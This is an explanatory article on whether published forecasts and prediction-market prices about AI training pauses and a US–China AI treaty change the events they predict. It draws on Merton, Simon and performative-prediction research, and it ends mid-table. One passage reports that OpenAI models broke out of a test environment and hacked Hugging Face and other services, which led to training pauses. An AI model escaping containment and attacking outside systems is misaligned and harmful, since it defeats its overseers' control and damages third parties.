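# Do published forecasts about AI pauses and treaties change whether they happen?

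## Published forecasts about AI pauses and treaties

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are websites that publish probabilities for future events. Since 2023, they have published forecasts on whether a leading AI company will halt the training of its models for safety reasons, and whether the United States and China will sign a treaty that controls AI development. Anyone can read these forecasts, including campaigners who want a pause and the executives and officials who would have to agree to one. If those people act differently because of a forecast, then publishing it has changed the chance of the event.

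### How a website arrives at a probability

Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs a forecasting platform that hosts many questions about AI. Users enter a probability for each question and can revise it when they like. The site combines these entries into a "community prediction", roughly the median of the recent ones. Each question has a closing date and resolution criteria, the written rules for what will count as a Yes. When the answer is known, the question "resolves" and the site awards forecasters points for accuracy.

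A prediction market's probability comes from the price at which people trade. Kalshi, a regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, list contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi's contract on AI pauses, *AIPAUSE*, pays $1.00. If it sells for 13 cents, a trader who thinks a pause is 20% likely values the contract at 20 cents and buys, while one who thinks a pause is 5% likely sells. The price stops moving when neither side wants to trade more, and people read a price of 13 cents as a 13% chance of a pause.

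That reading is approximate. If an event is priced at 3 cents, a trader who is certain it will never happen must tie up 97 cents, perhaps for months, to earn 3 cents, so prices for very unlikely events can stay too high. Where few people trade, a single order can set the price. A third site, Manifold, works like a market but uses play money.

### One company, several companies, or states

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training or developing advanced AI. A company can start or end one on its own. The main obstacle is competition. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes laboratories that want to look careful without slowing so much that they lose customers to a rival's more capable model. Some companies have tried to commit to pauses in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to stop training powerful models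 if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A coordinated pause is harder, because rivals have to stop together and believe that the others have stopped. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes three requirements. The industry would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be the models' capabilities, the computing power that goes into them, or the share of resources spent on new systems. It would then need a way to check compliance, such as outside evaluators with access to internal models and logs, though Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Finally, the government would have to allow the arrangement, which antitrust law may block, and bind any company that defects.

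With a treaty, governments make the decision instead of companies. A treaty could bind companies that would never volunteer to pause, but states that distrust each other would have to agree to it. It also need not include a pause, and could instead provide for monitoring large training runs. These differences matter for reading the forecasts because the published questions cover more than one kind of event.

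### The published probabilities

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the main treaty question, opened in March 2024. It covers any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development" and has separate forecasts for several years. In July 2025 the community gave a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, little changed from 20%, 30% and 37% nine months earlier. The question for 2025, which stood at 1% in that earlier reading, resolved No on 1 January 2025. The other three remain open.

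Taken together, the July forecasts imply a fairly steady chance of a treaty. If none exists by 2030, the chance is about one in seven over the following five years, and about one in seven again over the five after that. The forecasters put a 60% chance on no treaty before 2040. A weak monitoring agreement would count as a treaty, so the remaining 40% is not the chance of a treaty that stops any AI development.

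Metaculus has published several questions about company pauses. Two of its users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), wrote the earliest to close, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, which was about whether companies would pause models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". It resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025.

A second question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), was broader and had a later deadline of 1 January 2026. It asked whether any of the three companies would announce a pause in all training runs "above a certain size for safety reasons". The community prediction was 5% in October 2024, 2.5% by mid-2025 and 0.1% by late 2025. The mid-2025 figure came from 85 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 1% to 5%.

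Much of that fall came from the deadline getting closer. About fifteen months remained in October 2024 and about six in mid-2025, so the forecast halved roughly in line with the time left, which need not mean that anyone had become more pessimistic about pauses themselves. A campaigner who saw only the headline number could easily have concluded that forecasters had. No pause of this kind seems to have happened before the deadline, since press reports describe OpenAI's pause of August 2026 as its first over safety, and Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal one.

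Manifold hosted a copy of this question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which was bound to resolve the same way as the original. It reproduces the original criteria, which include the sentence "The length of the pause does not matter," so a halt of one day would have counted. The copy stood at 12% in one reading and 4% in another, with fewer than sixty traders each time. In early 2025, Manifold also gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in force on 1 January 2028.

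Kalshi's 2026 contract is looser still. It pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's price-tracking page *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Five days later it was 13%, according to *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare.

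Little money was traded at those prices. ClearMarket listed about $5,000 in trades over the contract's life and $4 in the previous day. Longterm Wiki's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, an entry on the same contract, gives a volume of about $27,000 in February 2026. The two sites evidently count differently, but either sum is tiny for an exchange that handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). The Longterm Wiki entry also records traders' complaints that companies often delay a model for safety without calling it a pause, and that the contract came close to a bet on whether The New York Times would print a certain kind of article, because Kalshi had named the newspaper as the source for verification.

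A wider definition can raise the forecast further. Manifold's market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% in May 2026, about double Kalshi's price a few weeks later. It counts a delayed product release if the company names safety as the main reason. Only three people had traded on it, so the gap may reflect the definition or only those three people's opinions.

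### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Kalshi's price of 10% to 13% dates from the month Anthropic called for the option of a verified pause. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a mechanism through which the leading laboratories could slow or stop frontier training together, to allow time for safety research and for institutions to adapt. Anthropic attached strict limits to the idea and planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss it.

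The first actual pauses came from single companies. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models meant for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

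OpenAI had also already committed, in its safety policy, to pausing development if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might do so. Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed a pause of its own. After two incidents that came to light in late July, it had spent several weeks without training some of the models it had yet to release.

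On a plain reading, either pause meets Kalshi's condition. The contract expires early once a qualifying event occurs, but the exchange can review an outcome before paying, and it is unconfirmed whether it has paid on these events. A Yes resolution would not make 13% a bad forecast, since events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight. The sequence of events is also little evidence of whether the price influenced the pauses. OpenAI attributed its pause to its models' capabilities and the state of its security, and its executives are unlikely to have considered a market with $4 of daily trading. Both companies also disclosed their pauses after the fact, so for a time outside traders were pricing an event that had already happened.

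Over the same weeks, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. By mid-September, Leicht and Singer put the number at nearly 1,400. Some in the industry credited the letter with the two pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

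On the weekend of 12 September, the leaders of several AI companies publicly called for a slowdown. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to "new commitments" from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A treaty would need both the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies start to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

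On the morning of 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X, "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." The financial site 24/7 Wall St. put the post on its homepage the same day and published a short item about it, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The site described Anthropic as one of the largest buyers of computing power and warned that a pause "of any duration" would hit suppliers of chips, hardware and power first. It called the probability "far too high" for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, on the ground that prediction markets combine bets made with real money.

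The item left out how much money that was and how the contract defined a pause. Whether 40% was reasonable depends mostly on that definition. Anthropic had already halted some training for several weeks that summer and was campaigning for an industry-wide slowdown, so 40% might have been reasonable if a brief, partial halt counted, but it would have been astonishingly high for a complete stop to all training within three weeks. The financial reasoning was also shaky. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August pause, and Forlini reports that the accompanying security measures raised the computing needed for parts of training by 20% on average, which would tend to help a chip maker.

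The exact rules of Polymarket's October contract and how it resolved are unconfirmed. Anthropic's next major announcement came on 30 November, a month after the deadline. Amodei said the company would delay its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026) reports that pretraining moved from November to January at the earliest, and describes a new 14-day waiting period before certain uses of new frontier models. Delaying a run planned for November could not have made an October contract pay out, even for bettors who were roughly right that Anthropic would soon slow down.

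### Who sees the numbers

Investors saw the October figure in a financial news feed. Forty minutes after the Anthropic post, Polymarket posted another forecast, a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) turned that forecast into advice too, describing anyone waiting for a crash before buying as "betting against the crowd". The site's copies of the two posts showed almost no replies or likes, but that is weak evidence of how many people read the homepage.

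Journalists and bloggers treat prediction market prices as evidence of what informed people expect. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* surveyed bets on AI for readers of The Information, a technology publication. Drew had earlier reported on companies trying to stop employees from betting with confidential knowledge. *Mantic Monday*, from the widely read newsletter Astral Codex Ten, used market prices to judge how badly a US government sanction had hurt Anthropic. The chance of Anthropic being valued above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, and the newsletter concluded that the sanction had had no effect.

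Some forecasts have been made for campaigners and officials. In 2023 Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the group whose open letter for a six-month pause had gathered over 25,000 signatures in five weeks. About twenty people took part, and on average five or six of them forecast each question. One scenario ended in a US-led treaty banning the largest training runs, which China resisted at first but later joined in return for access to AI chips. The organisers meant the results to support US policymakers and posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk or fund that work would see them. They cautioned that the numbers were not "fully authoritative", but people who quote a probability seldom repeat such caveats.

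People disagree about how this exposure affects the outcome. One argument is that low odds are self-fulfilling, because campaigners and donors who read them will conclude that a pause is hopeless and withdraw. Another is that supporters who see high odds may leave the work to others, making the treaty they expect less likely. If either argument is right, a campaign group might gain by trading in a prediction market to move the odds to the level that suits it. Sceptics can reply that publishing a forecast barely changes an event's probability, because few people see the numbers and companies and governments have stronger reasons for what they do. Hardly anyone has tested these claims on AI forecasts, so all sides rely on evidence from elections, protests, climate policy and experimental markets.

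## How a forecast can change the event it predicts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a healthy bank that fails because of a rumour. One day in 1932, some depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and queue up to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent.

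Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. One of his examples is a pair of countries whose leaders think that war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other, and the build-up helps cause the war. Forecasts about nature do not work like this, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton also noted the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people's reaction to a prediction makes it fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) that traffic forecasts can do this. When a navigation service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

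A published probability can also be self-fulfilling, making the outcome it predicts more likely, or self-defeating, making that outcome less likely. A 4% forecast for an AI treaty predicts that there probably won't be one, so it is self-fulfilling if publishing it lowers the chance of a treaty. In either case, the change in the event's probability is a performative effect.

A probability that changes its own outcome need not be false, unlike Merton's rumour, which was false when it began. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore widens the definition to cover beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. For example, two forecasters could publish very different odds for the same treaty, and either could prove right because of how people reacted to the forecast.

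### From a number to an outcome

A published forecast can affect a treaty only through people. Someone has to read it, revise their view of the treaty's chances, and do more or less work as a result. That change in effort then has to affect whether governments sign. If any of these steps is missing, publishing the forecast has no effect on the treaty.

Beliefs can affect effort less than they seem to. Merton applied his idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to racial discrimination. He argued that white Americans thought black Americans were inferior, so they refused to spend money on educating them and then cited the shortage of black graduates as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Similarly, a donor who says they stopped funding treaty campaigns because of low odds may have wanted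 to stop anyway.

Effort may also fail to change the outcome. If OpenAI paused training in 2026 purely for the security reasons it gave, campaigners could have doubled or halved their work that summer without affecting the decision.

A single function can combine the three links. Let p be the published probability of an event, and let f(p) be the event's true probability once people have reacted to p. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same whatever the website publishes, so its graph is a flat line. If the graph slopes upwards, publishing a higher number makes the event more likely, and if it slopes downwards, less likely. A steeper slope means a stronger reaction. With a slope of 0.1, raising the published number by ten points raises the true chance by one point.

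Suppose ten groups could campaign for an AI treaty. The treaty has a 4% chance if none of them campaigns, and each group that does adds six percentage points, up to 64% if all ten do. Suppose also that the groups believe whatever odds the website publishes, and that one group drops out for every ten-point rise in those odds. Each ten-point rise then lowers the treaty's actual chance by six points, which is a slope of −0.6.

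The slope is closer to zero if any link is weaker. If the groups moved their own estimates only half as far as the published number, the slope would be −0.3. If each group added a tenth of a point to the treaty's chances instead of six points, the slope would be −0.01, and the true chance would stay between 4% and 5% whatever anyone published. Six points per group is an assumption to keep the arithmetic clear. The real figure for an AI treaty is unknown and could easily be much smaller.

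### Whether a correct forecast can exist

If people react to forecasts, a public forecast may be impossible to get right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it was impossible, at least in economics, because an authoritative forecast would change what businesses did and so make itself wrong. The forecaster could publish a number corrected for this reaction, but people would react to the correction too, and so on without end.

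Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls, which might draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect anything because the forecaster keeps them secret, from public ones, which can. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it. Such a forecast is a fixed point, a published probability p that is still correct after the reaction, so f(p) = p in the notation above.

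Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a drawing of a square. The published probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the true probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The function f, which gives the true probability for each published probability, is an unbroken line inside the square from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom corner, and ends on or below it, because the diagonal ends at the top corner. The line must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the published probability at that point is correct.

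The proof assumes that f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never makes the true chance jump. Without this assumption, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that all ten groups campaign when the published odds are below 20% and stop when the odds reach 20%. The true chance is then 64% after any forecast below 20% and 4% after any other, so every possible forecast is wrong. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 64% and 4% forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought this problem into machine learning, gives a more extreme example, in which any prediction below one half makes the event certain and any other prediction rules it out.

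The 1954 proofs assume continuity, but *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the objection that social life seldom works so smoothly, which would mean the proofs rarely apply. The objection has some force for AI pauses, since a handful of executives and officials make the decision, and each of them either agrees or refuses. But f is a probability, and it can be fairly smooth even when each choice is all-or-nothing. If the ten groups stopped at ten different levels of the odds, instead of all at 20%, the true chance would fall in steps of six points. There would then always be a number to publish that was within about three points of the resulting true chance. Uncertainty about where each group's limit lies would smooth the steps further.

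*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can get around a jump by choosing their number at random. If all the groups stop at 20%, a website could publish just under 20% about 27% of the time and exactly 20% otherwise. The treaty's average chance would then be 20%, in line with the average forecast. The forecast would still be of little use to readers on any particular day, because the true chance would be either 64% or 4%.

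Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to know f to find it, and f includes how far people will believe it, as Palacio-Vera notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). The correct number changes with how much people trust the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

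Prediction markets may avoid the need for one person to know everything. A trader who expects campaigners to react to the price can factor that in when deciding whether to buy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) models such a market, in which prices settle close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price. That condition is doubtful for contracts on AI pauses, which are thinly traded.

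### Two ways for ten groups to react

The groups' efforts may be strategic complements, meaning that each group's effort becomes more worthwhile when it expects others to contribute. Suppose each group thinks campaigning is worthwhile only if the treaty has at least a 20% chance. Two active groups would bring the chance to 16%, too low to attract anyone else. Three would bring it to 22%, and the other seven would join.

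If the groups take their estimate of the treaty's chances from a website, there are now two correct forecasts. If the website publishes 4%, nobody campaigns and the true chance is 4%. If it publishes 64%, everybody campaigns and the true chance is 64%. This version of f also has a jump at 20%, but an upward jump does not rule out a correct forecast. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but it isn't necessary for one.

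Alternatively, a group that thinks a treaty is already likely may decide that the other groups' work is enough and spend its money elsewhere. The groups' efforts are then strategic substitutes, meaning that each becomes less worthwhile when others are expected to contribute. Suppose that all ten groups campaign when the published odds, p, are zero, and that participation falls steadily to none when the odds are 100%. On average, 10 × (1 − p) groups campaign, and each adds six percentage points to the base chance of 4%, so f(p) = 0.04 + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.64 − 0.6p.

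| Published odds | Groups campaigning if all need odds of at least 20% | True chance | Groups campaigning if participation falls steadily | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 4% | 9.6 | 61.6% |
| 20% | 10 | 64% | 8 | 52% |
| 40% | 10 | 64% | 6 | 40% |
| 64% | 10 | 64% | 3.6 | 25.6% |

If participation falls steadily as the forecast rises, 40% is the only forecast that matches the true chance. At that forecast, six groups campaign, adding 36 points to the base chance of 4%. A forecaster who does not know f can still find 40% by trial and error, publishing each new true chance as the next forecast. If the website first publishes 4%, the true chance becomes 61.6%. Publishing 61.6% lowers it to about 27%, and publishing 27% raises it to about 48%. The next values are roughly 35%, 43% and 38%. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 40% from the one before, and its distance from 40%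 is two-fifths smaller.

Repeated updating does not always lead to the correct forecast. Suppose that participation falls from ten groups to none as the published odds rise from 20% to 60%, and that each extra point in the published odds lowers the actual odds by 1.5 points over that range. A correct forecast still exists, at 37.6%. But a website that starts at 30% and keeps correcting itself will publish 49%, then about 20%, then 63%, and will soon be switching between 4% and 64% indefinitely. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani made this distinction in reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to be about a series of failed forecasts that gradually catches up with the public's reaction. They had proved that a correct forecast exists, whether or not repeated correction leads to it.

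When efforts are complements, a correct forecast can also be almost impossible to maintain, because a small error grows with each update. Suppose the groups' limits vary instead of all being 20%, so that the number taking part rises steadily from zero to ten as the published odds rise from 15% to 25%. Forecasts of 4% and 64% are still correct, and 17.2% is now correct too. If the website publishes 17%, the true chance is 16%. Updating the forecast to 16% lowers the chance to 10%, and updating it to 10% lowers the chance to 4%. If the website starts at 18%, the same process raises the chance to 22%, then 46%, then 64%, which is sixty points higher than if it had started at 17%.

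Palacio-Vera builds a more general model from the same two reactions. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, it can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed. If a significant share are hermits, people correct their behaviour after each mistake, which pulls the outcome towards a stable level. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it.

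Real campaigns probably contain both kinds of people, and a single group may behave in both ways. It might give up on a treaty at 2%, work hardest at 30%, and move on to another cause at 90%. The graph of f would then slope upwards at low odds and downwards at high ones. The worry that low odds discourage advocates and the worry that high odds encourage free-riding could both be right about the same treaty. The low end of the graph is more relevant to company pauses, where published forecasts have so far often been below 15%, than to a treaty by 2040, which Metaculus users put at 40%.

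### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for a forecast that affects its own outcome. A forecast is performatively stable if, given how people react to it, no other number would score better. It is performatively optimal if no other number would score better when published in its place, with people reacting to that number instead.

Their definitions cover whole predictive models, but they simplify for a single probability. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a website publishes p, and that someone wants to know how another number, q, would have scored on the same events. The expected penalty for q is

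L(q, p) = f(p)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(p))q².

A published forecast p is stable if, with p held fixed, L(q, p) is lowest at q = p. This happens exactly when p = f(p), so the stable forecasts are the fixed points of f. A published forecast is optimal if it minimizes L(p, p), which takes into account how people react to the forecast.

When all ten groups need odds of at least 20%, both 4% and 64% are stable, but only 4% is optimal, which here means only that it has the lowest expected penalty for inaccuracy. Its expected penalty is 0.038, compared with 0.230 for 64%, because an event that rarely happens is easier to predict than one that happens about two-thirds of the time. Campaigners who want a treaty would much prefer the website to publish 64%.

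An optimal forecast can be wrong. When participation falls steadily, the stable forecast of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.240. Publishing about 42.7% lowers the true chance to about 38.4% and the penalty to 0.238. This forecast is four points too high, but publishing it makes the treaty slightly less likely and therefore slightly easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, and forecasting sites have to decide whether their scoring rules should reward it.

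Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal forecasts are close when people react only weakly to a forecast and the penalty meets certain technical conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes other cases in which a stable forecast performs arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues also work out when repeated updating is sure to reach a stable forecast. For a single probability and squared error, their condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. The ten groups with a slope of −0.6 meet this condition, but the groups with a slope of −1.5 do not, so their website ends up alternating between 4% and 64%.

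### Why a good record is weak evidence

Forecasting sites often defend their forecasts by pointing to their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A site can meet this standard even if its forecasts influence the events they predict.

A good calibration record does not show that a website's forecasts had no effect on events. Suppose each of a hundred separate treaties has a 4% chance of being signed, or 64% if ten groups campaign for it, and the groups campaign only if the published odds are at least 20%. If the website publishes 4% for every treaty, governments will sign about four, and if it publishes 64%, they will sign about 64. The website is well calibrated either way, and its record looks just like that of a website with no readers. Calibration compares the published probability with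 how often the events then happened. Measuring the forecasts' effect requires knowing how often the events would have happened with a different forecast or none, which the record does not include.

In Merton's example of a bank ruined by a rumour, someone who spread the rumour could point to the collapse as proof of having been right from the start. Merton called this a "reign of error". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar example, in which an AI model predicts a fall in share prices, its users sell, and prices fall as a result. Anyone who looked only at the predictions and outcomes might think, in Perdomo's words, that the model was "just a great predictor".

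*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more worrying example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the untreated patients die even earlier, and the model becomes better at separating those who will survive for six months from those who will not. A funder that dropped every treaty campaign with low odds could make the same mistake. More of those campaigns would fail, and the funder would take the failures as evidence of good judgement.

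Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on data from before doctors used it, and still well calibrated once they are using it to choose treatments, then using it has not changed the patients' outcomes. A forecasting site could in principle run a similar check by keeping some forecasts secret, publishing others, and comparing the results, but it would need a large number of similar events. A treaty between the United States and China by 2030 is a single event, and Metaculus has been publishing odds on it since 2024, so nobody can observe how the same negotiations would have gone without the published odds.

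A bad track record is no better evidence than a good one that forecasts change events. If a website gives a treaty a 64% chance, campaigners relax, and the treaty fails as a result, the forecast looks like an ordinary mistake.

The slope of f does not show how much publishing a forecast changes the treaty's chance compared with publishing none. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model. For forecasts, this is the case in which nobody publishes a number. Suppose that, without a published forecast, four of the ten groups would campaign on a hunch, giving the treaty a 28% chance. If a website publishes 4% and all four give up, the treaty's chance falls by 24 points. The slope at 4% is still zero, because the groups would also have given up if the website had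 published 5% or 10%.

Biggs tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Medical researchers can answer that question directly by giving some patients a painkiller openly and others the same drug secretly through a drip. Any difference in pain between the groups comes from belief. Researchers could test forecasts in a similar way by showing the published odds to some randomly chosen campaigners and donors but not to others, then comparing how much they work or give. This would measure whether the odds change beliefs and effort. It is much harder to test whether that effort changes what governments or AI companies do, because researchers cannot randomly assign campaigns to a large number of similar treaties.

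## The case that low odds discourage advocates

People who say that pessimism prevents an AI pause are mostly thinking of conversations, not forecasting websites. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), after months of asking people who feared AI why they weren't trying to slow it down. She caricatured their answers as a short dialogue. Some people decide to prevent a catastrophe by designing a superhuman AI "of perfect goodness", then give up after fifteen years because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping others from building dangerous AI, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

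Grace objected that the same people who put enormous effort into enormous technical problems treated every obstacle to a slowdown as a reason to drop the idea. She called this a "can't do attitude" and thought the field of AI safety would not exist if its founders had treated technical problems the same way. She did not claim that a slowdown was likely, but she tentatively thought that people should probably try, and that they should at least think about it first. She also listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

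### Keeping quiet about a halt

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named Gabe described a related habit among the AI safety researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to about pauses. They kept hearing that it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything) stopped, but that this was infeasible, so it was better to push for something feasible. According to this reasoning, anyone who also called for a halt would sound extreme and lose influence over the feasible proposal, so it was wiser not to mention a halt.

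Leahy and Gabe call this lying and think it is self-defeating. If everyone who wants a halt stays silent because the idea is outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming extreme, the idea will stay outside it. Leahy and Gabe complained that experts who privately wanted a halt were publicly endorsing "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. Politicians and others then told the pair that they were a minority even among people worried about AI.

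One reader replied that the silent experts were like someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance, which is ordinary politics and involves no lie. Another suggested that many of them don't believe all progress should stop. Leahy and Gabe didn't say how many experts privately agreed with them, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence came from discouragement and how much from disagreement.

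Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) argued against the idea that AGI is inevitable. Sharpe had just finished a twelve-week course on AI safety, and had noticed that people discussed when AGI would arrive but seldom whether to build it. He pointed to earlier cases of restraint, including biological weapons and nuclear testing, though he conceded that the comparisons were imperfect. But he wrote that a pause on all frontier AI was not currently feasible, and proposed agreeing now on the warning signs that should trigger one later.

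Holly Elmore, who heads the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, objected to that concession. She replied that when supporters treat a moratorium as unrealistic, "we weaken our position and make that more true". She thought supporters should enter negotiations asking for everything they wanted.

In April 2026, Grace pointed out in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI could be extremely dangerous, and asked what stops four such powerful people from arranging a pause. She also asked whether any of them could contact China's leader, if he is the obstacle. One reader answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei hold "borrowed" power, which they might lose if they stopped making progress. A few days earlier, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace had argued that talk of a race leads to "giving up instead of trying to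 coordinate" because it presents every rival as certain to continue.

### How discouragement could spread

The simplest case is volunteers, for whom writing to politicians in the evenings seems pointless if nothing will come of it. PauseAI's *The feasibility of a Pause* calls giving up the easy way out, since people who are powerless have no duty to act. A reader of *An easy coordination problem* on the discussion forum LessWrong reported a version of this, saying that they did not expect a pause and "for this reason" had put their hopes in alignment, the technical work of giving AI systems acceptable goals. This person was still concerned about AI, but the low odds had changed what they worked towards.

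A foundation choosing between a treaty campaign and technical research will also favour the research if it thinks the campaign is bound to fail. The clearest example, however, is a shift towards a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre for technical work on AI risk, changed its strategy in 2023 and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its objectives. In January 2024, MIRI said it had done so partly because meaningful government regulation "now appears more likely". But it had also concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which made a treaty more attractive by comparison. The change therefore doesn't show how much the better odds of regulation mattered on their own.

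An official who backs a treaty risks time and reputation on it, so has reason to avoid a cause that colleagues consider lost. Elmore argued that what counts as realistic depends partly on what the public says is realistic, which gives campaigners a reason never to call their own demand hopeless. It is plausible that officials avoid causes that look lost, but neither Elmore nor the other writers give an example of an official who stopped supporting a pause because its chances looked poor.

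Low odds could also reinforce the discouragement that helped produce them. Suppose that eight of ten organisations would call for a halt if they thought most of the others would. Each sees the others endorsing milder policies, concludes that it is almost alone, and endorses a milder policy too. Forecasters read the same public statements and publish low odds. The organisations then mistake those odds for independent evidence that nobody else wants a halt, which gives them another reason to keep endorsing milder policies.

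Rival governments or companies could face the same problem. Grace's 2022 essay includes a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. A side that builds loses one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a side that built alone takes ten units from the other. One side's average results are as follows.

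| | If the other side builds | If the other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

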